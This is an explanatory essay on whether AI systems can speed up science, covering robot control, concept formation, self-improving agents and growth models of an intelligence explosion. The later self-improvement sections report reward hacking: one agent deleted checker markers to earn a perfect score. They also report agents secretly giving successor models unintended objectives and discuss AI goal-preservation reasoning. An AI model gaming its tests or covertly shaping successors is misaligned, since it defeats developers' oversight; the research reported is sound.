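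It is harder to select material that teaches a system how to do research. Chen and colleagues mention "scientific amnesia", in which an automated researcher gets better results from one series of experiments to the next but accumulates no knowledge of method. A human scientist who spends a year on a failed approach usually learns to recognise the next one sooner. Current systems can record that the approach failed, but they cannot dependably use the record to improve their judgement.

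## What would more sensors and robot bodies add?

Practice on problems with checkable answers can make an AI much better at mathematics and programming, but finding out whether a new compound is toxic requires a measurement. With sensors and robots, the example researcher could make such measurements itself.

Some instruments detect things people can't, such as infrared light, the masses of molecules or a glacier's movement measured from orbit. A model could also take in many more readings at once than a person. If it controls equipment, it can test an idea instead of waiting for the right event to happen.

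The first of these gains is smaller than it sounds, because scientists already have infrared cameras and mass spectrometers. But they usually view the results as a graph or a false-colour picture, which shows only a few quantities at a time, while a model can receive all the numbers directly.

### How a new signal gets into a model

Suppose the example researcher wants to find a fungal disease in wheat before farmers notice it. Healthy leaves absorb most red light and reflect about half of the near-infrared light, which is invisible to people. Suppose that newly infected leaves reflect only 40% of the near-infrared, while their visible colour hardly changes. A satellite that measures ten bands of light could pick this up, and a developer could feed its images to a language model in three steps:

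1. Divide. Software cuts each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. With ten bands, each square is a list of 2,560 numbers.
2. Convert. Inside the model, every token is also a list of numbers, perhaps 4,000 of them. A small added network, called an encoder, turns the 2,560 readings into a list of that length, so the model can process the square as if it were a word.
3. Train. The developer gives the model many squares together with what people found in those fields. When the model's answer is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights of the encoder, and perhaps of the whole model.

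At first, the rest of the model can't use the encoder's output. After enough examples, the model may learn that a drop in near-infrared light often comes before reports of the disease. It can then combine this signal with weather records and what it has learned about fungi from text.

The third step is usually the hardest. Drought and thin cloud can also reduce the near-infrared light from a field. With a billion squares but only 500 field visits, the model can learn what wheat normally looks like by predicting hidden squares from their neighbours, but it has just 500 examples to learn from when working out which pattern is the fungus. More satellites would add little until someone inspected more fields.

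Reading everything would also take a lot of computation. If a million sensors each sent one reading a second, and each reading took one token, the hypothetical 200-billion-weight model would need about 2,000 of its hypothetical chips to read them. Those chips could run 20,000 copies of the researcher instead. Engineers would probably have simple programs pass on only the unusual readings, but someone would have to decide in advance what counts as unusual.

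### Why models still misread pictures

Leading models have had one extra sense, vision, for years, and it is still unreliable. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. One of their questions asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. If a model misreads a colour, its extra reasoning may start from the same mistake.

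*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on questions that call for intuition about a picture. Of these, 53% were errors of perception, 41% were failures to infer something the picture implied but didn't show, and only 5% were errors of abstract reasoning. The two most common mistakes were missing a decisive clue and misidentifying an object, a person or someone's role. On *HumanSightBench*, the best score for recognising text in images was 45.3%.

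Models do better than people at some visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) tested how well people and models could judge where things would be after something in a scene had moved. GPT-6 Astra answered 94.2% of the questions about relative position correctly, compared with 87.2% for people. On questions that involved a distance threshold, such as how many objects were near another one, it led by 14 points. People mostly went wrong by failing to update their picture of the scene after the movement. The comparison is approximate because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

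Human vision is hard for a model to match because people have specialised neural machinery for it. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom points out that this is why seeing feels easy and geometry feels hard, although seeing takes an enormous amount of computation. Nobody is born with machinery for reading infrared spectra, so a model could be mediocre at it and still beat every human. But if models make mistakes with photographs after training on huge numbers of them, a new sense with a few thousand labelled examples will probably take some time to become reliable.

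### Robots that general models control

A language model can control a robot by writing code. It receives an image from the robot's camera, writes a short program that moves the joints, looks at the result and corrects the program. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested models on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, and GPT-6.2 Astra played every melody correctly on a toy piano. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no attempt at the laundry task ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

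Real robots are harder to control, although the best models are improving quickly. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes tests by the robotics company XDOF, which had models operate a two-armed robot in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2%. The newer model spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

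Using language models to control robots is still slow and expensive. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) reports that the best language model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks in another real-robot test, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, calculates that this share would reach nine in ten within a year if the pace since September continued, or about one in four at the slower pace of the past two years. The higher projection is based on only three months of progress.

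Developers also train models specifically for robots. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed a toolbox in 93% of attempts, which the earlier model had always failed to do, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. The model also helped a humanoid sort parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes, however, that the company didn't disclose the number of trials. The laboratory tests included pipetting liquids, a task much closer to what a biologist needs than doing laundry is.

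Experiments with simulated robots show that much depends on how a model uses its sensors. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a test in which researchers removed one source of information at a time. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, success fell from 90% to 80%, and the number of planning decisions more than doubled. Without a record of its earlier actions, a model solved two of four block-placing problems instead of all four. In the two failures, it picked up the block, then kept repeating the same unsuccessful move. In another case, a model recognised a cooking pot and had all the camera information it needed to grip it well, but it gripped the pot awkwardly until someone told it to use the handles.

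The example researcher could send instructions to human technicians or purpose-built laboratory machines, so it wouldn't necessarily need a humanoid robot. A body of its own would matter most when technicians are too slow or too few, as they would be for a million copies of the researcher.

### The abstraction barrier

Even with excellent instruments, the researcher might run into the abstraction barrier and be unable to form a concept that existing science lacks. Genewein and colleagues point out that people extracted ideas such as force and causality from what they saw and did. A model that learns from human writing gets these ideas ready-made, and may never learn to extract new ones from raw data.

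The hypothesis comes from Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the study. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), which is mainly about consciousness, he argues that physical processes aren't inherently divided into symbols. A voltage in a chip counts as a 1 or a 0 only because somebody treats it that way, and he thinks only a being that has experiences can do this. If that is right, a camera wouldn't help, because its output is just more numbers that need someone to give them meaning.

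The weaker version of the barrier is only that training on human text doesn't teach a model to form concepts. This claim doesn't depend on any view about consciousness. If it is right, sensors and practice would be the obvious remedy, and Genewein and colleagues themselves suggest that interactive learning might address the barrier directly.

Their thought experiment about a model trained only on pre-Newtonian science is hard to carry out because so little old text survives. The nearest real attempts use later cut-off dates. Researchers at the University of Zurich trained a family of models called Ranke-4B on about 80 billion tokens of historical text. The earliest version's text stops at 1913, two years before Einstein completed general relativity. The researchers built the models to study how people of the time thought, not to test whether they could make discoveries. The models are also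 tiny by current standards, and were trained on less than a hundredth of the 22 trillion tokens used for the K2-Horizon models. If the 1913 version failed to find general relativity, nobody could tell whether the cause was the abstraction barrier or the model's size.

Other experiments suggest that machines can form concepts. *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (Ried, Eva and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple learning agent that develops abstract concepts and uses them in new situations. An unobserved variable is something like mass, which nobody sees directly but which explains both why an object tips a scale and why it is hard to push. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) discusses work by Schut and colleagues, who found new chess concepts inside AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. AlphaZero had never learned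 from a human game, so it can't have copied these concepts from people. However, its programmers gave it a board already divided into squares and pieces, so it didn't face the hardest part of the barrier, which is deciding what the pieces are.

Mathematics provides the most impressive evidence that AI systems can do more than repeat what they have read. In 2026, AI systems proved that fluids obeying the forced Navier–Stokes equations can develop infinite values in a finite time, and AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. People had failed at both for generations using the same published concepts.

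It is harder to say whether they formed new concepts. People had already stated both problems, and mathematics involves no sensor data. A long proof usually introduces new definitions, but a sceptic could call each of them a combination of older ideas. That objection would also apply to calculus, which Newton and Leibniz built from existing geometry and algebra. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) draws on Kant for a stricter standard, under which a new concept must make previously unavailable thoughts possible, not just summarise known patterns. No accepted test applies this standard to an AI. The mathematical results make the barrier less plausible in fields where a computer can check the answer, but leave open whether it exists in fields that start from messy observations.

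### Would a wider channel mean more understanding?

Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, suggests that limited bandwidth may be part of what makes people intelligent. As Genewein and colleagues summarise his argument, people can think far more than they can say, so they have to compress their thoughts into a few well-chosen abstractions and build good internal models of the world and each other. Lawrence measures this gap with an "embodiment factor", the ratio of internal processing capacity to the rate of input and output. Machines have a low factor because they communicate quickly relative to how much they process, so they may never need deep abstractions and may not learn to form them.

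Johannes Kepler reduced Tycho Brahe's long tables of Mars's positions in the sky to an ellipse. A machine that could store and transmit any number of tables would have less reason to look for the ellipse. It could predict Mars's position well enough from past ones, but it could not do the same for a newly discovered planet.

But other things besides a narrow channel to the outside can force compression. A model with billions of weights can't memorise trillions of varied tokens, so training already rewards it for finding general patterns. Developers could also test it on planets it has never observed, or make its copies communicate in short messages. Lawrence's argument is a good reason not to assume that ten times as many sensors will bring ten times as much understanding, but a weaker reason to think machines can't understand. Genewein and colleagues note that current models seem able to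 reason with human abstractions, but are unsure whether this is enough.

### How fast can experiments go?

A new concept also has to be tested in the physical world, which Genewein and colleagues call the embodied bottleneck. An AI may think of a biological mechanism in seconds, but the experiments to confirm it can run only as fast as the reactions and organisms involved.

Cells grow at very different rates. Growing a million cells from one takes about 20 doublings, which is less than seven hours for gut bacteria that double about every 20 minutes in good conditions, but nearly three weeks for the many human cells that divide about once a day. By Amdahl's law, the time spent waiting for cells to grow limits how much a project gains from faster thinking.

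But the researcher can reduce the number of rounds. Suppose one of 1,024 genes makes a cell resist a drug, and each test takes a week. Testing one gene at a time could take almost 20 years. If a single test can switch off any set of genes, the researcher can rule out half the candidates each week and finish in ten weeks. With 1,024 dishes and enough robots, it can test every gene separately in one week. Both methods work only because the researcher could list all the possibilities in advance. When nobody could have thought of the next question without seeing the last result, the rounds have to happen in order.

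Automated laboratories have achieved this kind of saving. In 2020, a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool carried out 688 experiments in eight days, using earlier results to choose each batch. It found a mixture that was six times as active as its starting mixture at producing hydrogen with light. In 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed over 36,000 reactions for an automated laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. The work took only six rounds, so an average of about 6,000 reactions ran between one decision and the next.

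In both cases the goal was a number that a machine could measure, and people had chosen the ingredients. In a more ambitious project, the difficulty was interpreting the results. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used robots to mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays. In 2023 its developers announced that in 17 days it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. Other chemists, including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They argued that in many cases the software had mistaken a disordered version of a known material for a new, ordered one. Although the X-ray data were available to everyone, human experts took months to establish what the laboratory had made.

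## How can an AI system improve its own software?

Research on AI software doesn't require physical experiments, so a computer can often test an idea within hours. The example researcher is also competent at AI engineering, so its owner could have it work on its own design. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when each improved system helps make the next one.

A system can keep getting better without getting better at improving itself, just as a car maker can bring out a better car every year with the same designers. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) use "improver" to mean the mechanism that proposes changes, tests them and decides which to keep. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires the improver to get better as well.

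### Four layers that a system can change

The scaffold is the easiest layer to change, because an agent can open and edit it like any other program. The agent might replace a tool that displays whole files with one that displays chosen lines, or write down a procedure for later use. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools during a task. Such additions don't always help. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which procedures written by people raised agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while procedures written by models made no measurable difference.

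An AI system's weights are hard to edit directly because nobody knows which of these several billion numbers to adjust to make a model better at, for example, chemistry. The system can change them only by choosing examples or rewards and then running a training program. It can change the training method or the architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers) by editing that program. It can also propose a better circuit for the chips used to train and run it.

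The table compares the four layers. The time for one round, or generation time, affects how quickly gains can build on each other.

| What changes | Time for one round | Who does the work in 2026 | Limit if the other layers stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Hours | Agents, using tests that people choose | What the model can do with ideal tools and instructions |
| Weights | Hours to weeks for further training; months for a new model | Engineers with AI help; agents alone in some experiments | The quality of the data and checks, and the size of the model |
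| Training method and architecture | Minutes for a small trial; months for a leading model | Researchers and agents together | The available data and computing power |
| Chip design | Usually more than a year, with manufacturing | Engineers, with AI for parts of the design | The same abilities, only faster or cheaper |

Gains at different layers can multiply. If a new scaffold halves the number of tokens a task needs and a new chip produces tokens twice as fast, the system can finish its thinking four times as fast. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, counts around 30 sublevels at which an AI could improve. He argues that small gains across them could produce a mild superintelligence, even with diminishing returns at each sublevel and no recursion. Independent gains of 10% at each of the 30 would multiply to a factor of about 17 (1.1³⁰).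 Real gains overlap, so the total would be smaller. For example, a model that learns to plan well no longer needs the part of the scaffold that planned for it.

Genewein and colleagues compare changes to an AI's code and hardware with genetic evolution. People have become more capable mostly through culture and the division of labour, because their genes change so slowly. An AI can change its own code in an afternoon, so such changes could matter much more for AI than genetic changes have for people.

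### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile by its own standards.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has a set of axioms, which are formal statements about its hardware, its own code, its environment and its goal. The goal is a number to maximise, such as the total reward over the machine's remaining life. The search program generates possible rewrites and tries to prove, for one of them, that

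expected reward after making this rewrite now > expected reward after leaving the code as it is.

The right-hand side includes everything the machine might do if it left its code alone for now, such as finding a better rewrite later. A proof therefore shows that making this change now is better than waiting for another. The proof searcher is part of the code, so the machine can improve that too.

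The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. As Schmidhuber acknowledges, his Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, however large.

The more important limit is that proving a change would help is impractical. Suppose the example researcher considers giving itself a tool for searching code. To prove that the tool would help, it would need to prove how its billions of weights would respond to the tool in every project it might work on. Experience with similar tools would suggest an answer but wouldn't prove it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a useful-looking testing tool can confuse an agent in a setting the tool wasn't designed for.

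Proof is still practical for narrower claims. For example, a system can sometimes prove that a faster version of a sorting program gives the same results as the original. Genewein and colleagues suggest that agents could use such proofs to patch critical parts of themselves safely. But a proof that a patch breaks nothing doesn't show that the patched system is better at research.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

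The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with trial and selection. It starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. Each round has four steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few working offspring have the best chance, but any agent with room to improve can be chosen.
2. Diagnose. A separate model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
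3. Edit. The parent makes the change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. Test. The child attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real problems from software projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0% after 80 rounds. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The model's weights stayed the same, so all the improvement came from the scaffold. For example, the agents learned to replace a particular piece of text instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best.

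The archive was essential. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working agent, the SWE-bench score reached just 23.0%. When they always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent, it reached 39.7%. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, so a greedier search would have abandoned its lineage.

The finished scaffolds didn't help every model equally. The scaffold from the SWE-bench run raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0% to 59.5%. The one from the Polyglot run, developed with OpenAI's o3-mini, raised the scores of two Claude models by just over one point each. Some of the improvements probably fixed weaknesses specific to one model.

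Later systems of this kind have scored much higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores on 60 tasks selected from SWE-bench Verified. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges a potential parent by how well its descendants do, scored 56.7%, and a more recent system that uses a small open model scored 78.3%. These scores don't show how much better self-improvement has become, because the systems also used different models. Running such systems is still expensive. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), which describes a system where groups of agents share experience, estimates that a full run on SWE-bench costs about $13,000, mostly for testing.

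### Does the improver get better?

To test whether a rewritten improver is better than the original, researchers can start a run with each one from the same system. Three experiments have included this kind of comparison.

| Experiment | What it measured | Original improver | Rewritten improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Best score on SWE-bench after 80 rounds | 39.0% | 50.0% |
| MetaRSI | Points gained in the second round | 4.9 | 7.2 |
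| AIDE² | Average final score in three runs | 0.782 | 0.780 |

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents that had rewritten themselves were better at producing further agents than the original agent. Of the new agents, 51.3% could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent did all the editing. But the agents could not change the rules for choosing which agents to modify or the model that diagnosed failures. The experiment also had an advantage because editing an agent's code is itself a programming task. An agent that got better at biology wouldn't automatically get better at rewriting itself. *Hyperagents* (2026) tries to remove this dependence on programming tasks by letting the system also edit the procedure that generates its modifications.

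*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) has the clearest positive result. Two branches started from the same improved system with the same budget, and the one with the rewritten improver gained about 50% more. Returns still shrank in both branches, and by the fifth round the gain had fallen to 0.7 points with the original improver and 1.4 with the rewritten one. Liu and colleagues report five-round totals of 20.7 and 26.2 points, an increase of about a quarter, not counting the resources used to rewrite the improver.

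In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI in which one agent rewrote the scaffold of another that carried out AI research tasks. Over eight days the first agent, which was not itself improved, proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The research agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. It also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks that had played no part in the selection, including one on weather forecasting.

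Srikanth and colleagues then had an improved agent, taken from the middle of the run, do the rewriting. They call this an "ignition test", because self-improvement can accelerate only if the new agents are better at making improvements than the old one. The new agent got close to its final score in about 20 rounds, while the engineers' agent needed about 40, but both ended at almost the same level. The researchers consider the test inconclusive because each agent had only three runs.

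### Loops that reach the weights, the training and the chips

A better scaffold can't give a model knowledge or judgement that its weights don't support. In 2025, MIT researchers tested SEAL, a method that lets a model change its own weights. The model read a passage, wrote its own study notes, trained on them, and then answered questions without seeing the passage again. Two rounds of reinforcement learning, which rewarded notes that led to better answers, raised accuracy from 39.7% to 47.0%. The model got better at improving itself because it had learned to write more useful training material. But when it studied one passage after another, it began to forget the earlier ones.

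Agents can also run longer training projects. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that handled all the post-training of a model with 30 billion weights. It chose the data, launched the training runs and decided which changes to keep, over four rounds and several weeks, without human help. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and came eighth out of about 4,000. In a shorter test, *RSI-Master* (2026) gave agents 12 hours to post-train a model. Its own system gained an average of 6.35 points in the second half of that time, compared with 1.81 to 4.35 for three other agents. Both experiments produced a trained model, but neither tested whether that model would make a better trainer.

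Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a very simple version of the research loop in March 2026 under the name autoresearch. An agent edits a training program, trains a small language model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model predicts unseen text better. It can run about 12 experiments an hour. Karpathy reported that after about two days and 700 experiments, the agent had found about 20 useful changes. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours. The experiments did not change the agent itself. Leading models are also much larger than the ones it trained, and a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

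AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is the best-known case of AI improving the systems it depends on. It keeps a collection of programs, uses Google's Gemini models to modify the promising ones, and scores the results automatically. According to Google DeepMind, one of AlphaEvolve's programs recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity by assigning jobs to machines more efficiently. Another made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened the whole training by 1%. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit for one of Google's AI chips.

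These savings are worth a lot of money to Google, but they amount to little self-improvement. If every round shortened training by 1%, it would take 69 rounds to halve the training time. AlphaEvolve also didn't redesign its own search procedure. It benefits only when cheaper training leads to a better Gemini model that can propose the changes. A factory also has to make a new chip design before anyone can use it, and Genewein and colleagues expect such physical steps to slow the whole process.

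### A loop improves whatever its test measures

All of these loops depend on a test to decide which changes to keep, and a change can raise the score without making the system better. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop agents from claiming that they had run tools when they hadn't. The checking program looked for markers in the agents' records. One agent removed the markers, so the checker found nothing wrong and gave it a perfect score.

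Chance can also make a loop record false improvements. Suppose 20 versions of an agent all have a 50% chance of solving each task, and each version attempts 60 tasks. The highest-scoring version will typically score about 62% by luck. A loop that kept it would record a 12-point improvement even though the agent was no better.

More testing reduces this problem, but confirming a small improvement takes many tests. Turchin cites a chess programmer's estimate that it takes more than 10,000 games to confirm that a new version of a program is 1% better. Even that may be too few. If the new version won 5,050 games and lost 4,950, its lead of 100 would be no larger than the typical lead between two equal programs. Over 40,000 games, the same winning rate would give a lead of 400, twice what luck typically produces over that many games. Chess programs can play games quickly, but the example researcher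 might need months to complete a single research project.

There is no agreed test for superhuman ability in general. Experts have to judge work that computers can't check, and they may not recognise when a theory is better than their own. Turchin points out that most tasks of known difficulty have already been solved. Genewein and colleagues consider this evaluation problem one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement, which could stall or go wrong if feedback doesn't improve as fast as the systems do.

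One remedy is to hide the test used for selection. In AIDE², the research agents could see their scores on one set of data, but the loop selected them by their scores on another. Their rate of cheating on a separate set of programming tasks fell from 55% to 32%, although the loop did not select for honesty. One agent repaired a faulty scoring program instead of exploiting it. But a hidden test becomes less reliable each time a loop uses it to choose a winner, because the loop favours agents that happen to suit that test. Developers therefore need a further set of tasks to confirm the result. A hidden test also can't detect faults its designers didn't anticipate.

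Even infrequent outside checks can help. In Chen and colleagues' Mirror Loop study, models criticised and revised their own work ten times. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55% as the models increasingly reworded what they already had. A single outside check in the third round got them making progress again. A-Evolve-Training also benefited from an outside measure. When its internal score kept reaching record highs but its external results didn't improve, the system began treating a high internal score as evidence against a change. Nobody knows how much outside checking a loop would need over hundreds of rounds.

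Another approach is to improve the test along with the system. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Liu et al., 2026) describes a system that develops agents and their evaluators together, such as an agent that writes papers and another that reviews them. The pair could drift towards papers that only this reviewer rates highly, so the system compares evaluators' judgments with known correct answers before it replaces an evaluator. This protection weakens as the system moves on to questions whose answers nobody knows.

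Turchin suggests testing a system by having it compete against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did. This works at any level of ability, but only for contests with a clear winner. For example, two copies could compete to find flaws in each other's software. But if they debated which disease to study first, the more persuasive copy might win even if its choice were worse.

Even when a test is accurate, a system can keep getting better at answering a question that is no longer worth asking. Chen and colleagues call this "frame lock-in," and the system's scores on that question cannot reveal it.

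### Would a system risk changing its own goals?

Schmidhuber's rule protects the machine's goal, because the machine judges every rewrite by its current goal. Trial and selection doesn't protect the goal, because it selects for test scores, and two systems with different goals can get the same score. A system that cared about its goal might therefore have a reason not to modify itself.

Suppose the example researcher's only goal is to cure a certain disease, and it has a 40% chance of succeeding. A more capable successor would have a 60% chance if it kept the goal, and no chance if it didn't. If q is the probability that the goal gets lost, building the successor makes sense only when

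0.6 × (1 − q) > 0.4,

which means that q must be less than one third. If the successor's chance of success were only 44%, q would have to be less than about 9%. A small upgrade can justify only a small risk, and the risks add up over many upgrades. With a 1% risk of losing the goal each time, the chance that it survives 100 rounds is about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰).

The researcher would struggle to estimate q. Training changes billions of weights at once, and nobody can confidently determine a model's goals from its weights. Formal proof also faces a difficulty, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 and named the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Before trusting a successor that acts on its own proofs, a system would ideally prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same rules of proof, this amounts to proving that its own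 rules are reliable, which a consistent system of this kind cannot do.

Turchin describes a trade-off between two risks when an AI improves its own software. A system that edits its own code while running may break itself and stop. If it builds a separate successor instead, it survives a failed attempt, but a working successor could become its rival.

A cautious system might therefore prefer upgrades that don't change its weights, such as faster chips, more copies or better tools. Even changes to the scaffold carry some risk. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a tampered benchmark led self-modifying coding agents to adopt unsafe instructions. Later versions of the agents kept those instructions after the researchers switched to a clean benchmark.

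This reluctance might not slow progress much. Developers decide when to train a new model, and they don't need the old one's consent. A model may have no lasting goal of its own, or its goals may favor whatever successor its developers choose. Even a system with a goal to protect may risk more by staying as it is than by changing if a rival is about to overtake it.

A system that did want to preserve its goals could try to pass them on instead of refusing to help. Liu and colleagues describe research on agents that help to train the next model and secretly give it objectives its developers didn't intend. The new model can still perform well on the main task, so testing only that task would not expose the change.

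## When would self-improvement accelerate, and when would it fade?

When an AI system helps build its successor, each improvement makes further research more productive but also uses up one of the easier ideas. Progress speeds up if the gain in productivity outweighs the added difficulty of finding the next one, and slows down if it doesn't.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in their report for Forethought, a research organisation. Suppose the example researcher's owner has a fixed set of chips that can run only one copy at first. Each copy writes one paper a month. The improvements in the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, two copies need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four copies need four and a half months. Progress continues, but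 each doubling takes longer than the last.

Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third four and a half. Two copies need 1.5 months for the second, and four copies need about 1.1 months for the third. The research still gets harder, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. If every later doubling followed this pattern, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. The dividing line between the two cases is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

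### The basic growth equation

Economists describe such feedback with the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of the technology, which in this case is the amount of research an AI does per unit of compute. The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises, k sets the overall pace, and r is the strength of the feedback. When r is 1, A grows exponentially, like money at a fixed rate of interest. For any other r, the time it takes to get from A₀ to A₁ is

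t = (A₀^(1−r) − A₁^(1−r)) / (k(r − 1)).

The table starts from A = 1 with k = 1 per year.

| Gain in A | r = 0.75 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 3.1 years | 2.3 years | 1.75 years |
| 10 to 100 | 5.5 years | 2.3 years | 0.98 years |
| 100 to 1,000 | 9.8 years | 2.3 years | 0.55 years |

With r = 1.25, the intervals shrink so quickly that A passes every finite level before the end of the fourth year, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. The equation must stop describing events accurately by the date of the singularity, but it may describe them well until shortly before then.

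### Crowding and harder ideas

The basic equation doesn't explain what determines r. Most recent work starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The other two symbols stand for the two kinds of diminishing returns in research.

λ (lambda) measures crowding. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a value of 0.75, at which 100 times the research effort speeds up progress only about 30 times (100^0.75 ≈ 32).

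λ could be higher or lower for AI researchers than for human ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that it would be closer to 1, because a field that keeps hiring people has to accept less able ones, while the millionth copy of a model is as able as the first. But copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, which would lower λ.

β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, once A has risen 100-fold, the same researchers achieve only a tenth of their former percentage growth (100^−0.5). With β = 1 they achieve a hundredth. AI research has already used up some of its easiest gains. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from, which was the Chinchilla team's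 discovery.

If the number of researchers stays fixed and β is above zero, growth in A has to slow down. Jones's explanation for why technology has nevertheless grown exponentially is that the population grew exponentially too, and supplied more researchers. AI could supply them much faster. If C is the compute available for research, the amount of AI labour is

L = CA,

because chips that run the software twice as efficiently can run twice as many copies. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

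dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β).

With a fixed amount of compute, this reduces to the basic equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates when λ is greater than β and fades when λ is smaller. For example, if λ is 0.75, a β of 0.5 gives the accelerating case in the table (r = 1.25), and a β of 1 gives the fading one (r = 0.75).

Eth and Davidson use r for the ratio λ/β instead, as do most people who have tried to measure it. From here on, "returns ratio" means λ/β, and r keeps its original meaning. The returns ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. It is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so the threshold is the same, but its values otherwise differ from those of r. The two examples above have returns ratios of 1.5 and 0.75.

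Progress can be fast even if the returns ratio is below 1. Suppose the ratio is 0.7 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. In Eth and Davidson's model, each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency still rises about 30-fold in under a year before progress becomes much slower.

### Estimates of the returns ratio

No research field is fully automated yet, but researchers can study how much human effort has improved efficiency in the past. If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, the returns ratio is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms of all kinds, Eth and Davidson start from a median improvement of 28% a year on large problems. As a proxy for research effort, they use employment in programming and the number of computer science degrees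 in the United States, which grew by about 7% a year. This gives a ratio of about 4, which they advise treating with particular caution.

They put more weight on Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. It also studied several related fields.

| Field | Returns ratio, central estimate |
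|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
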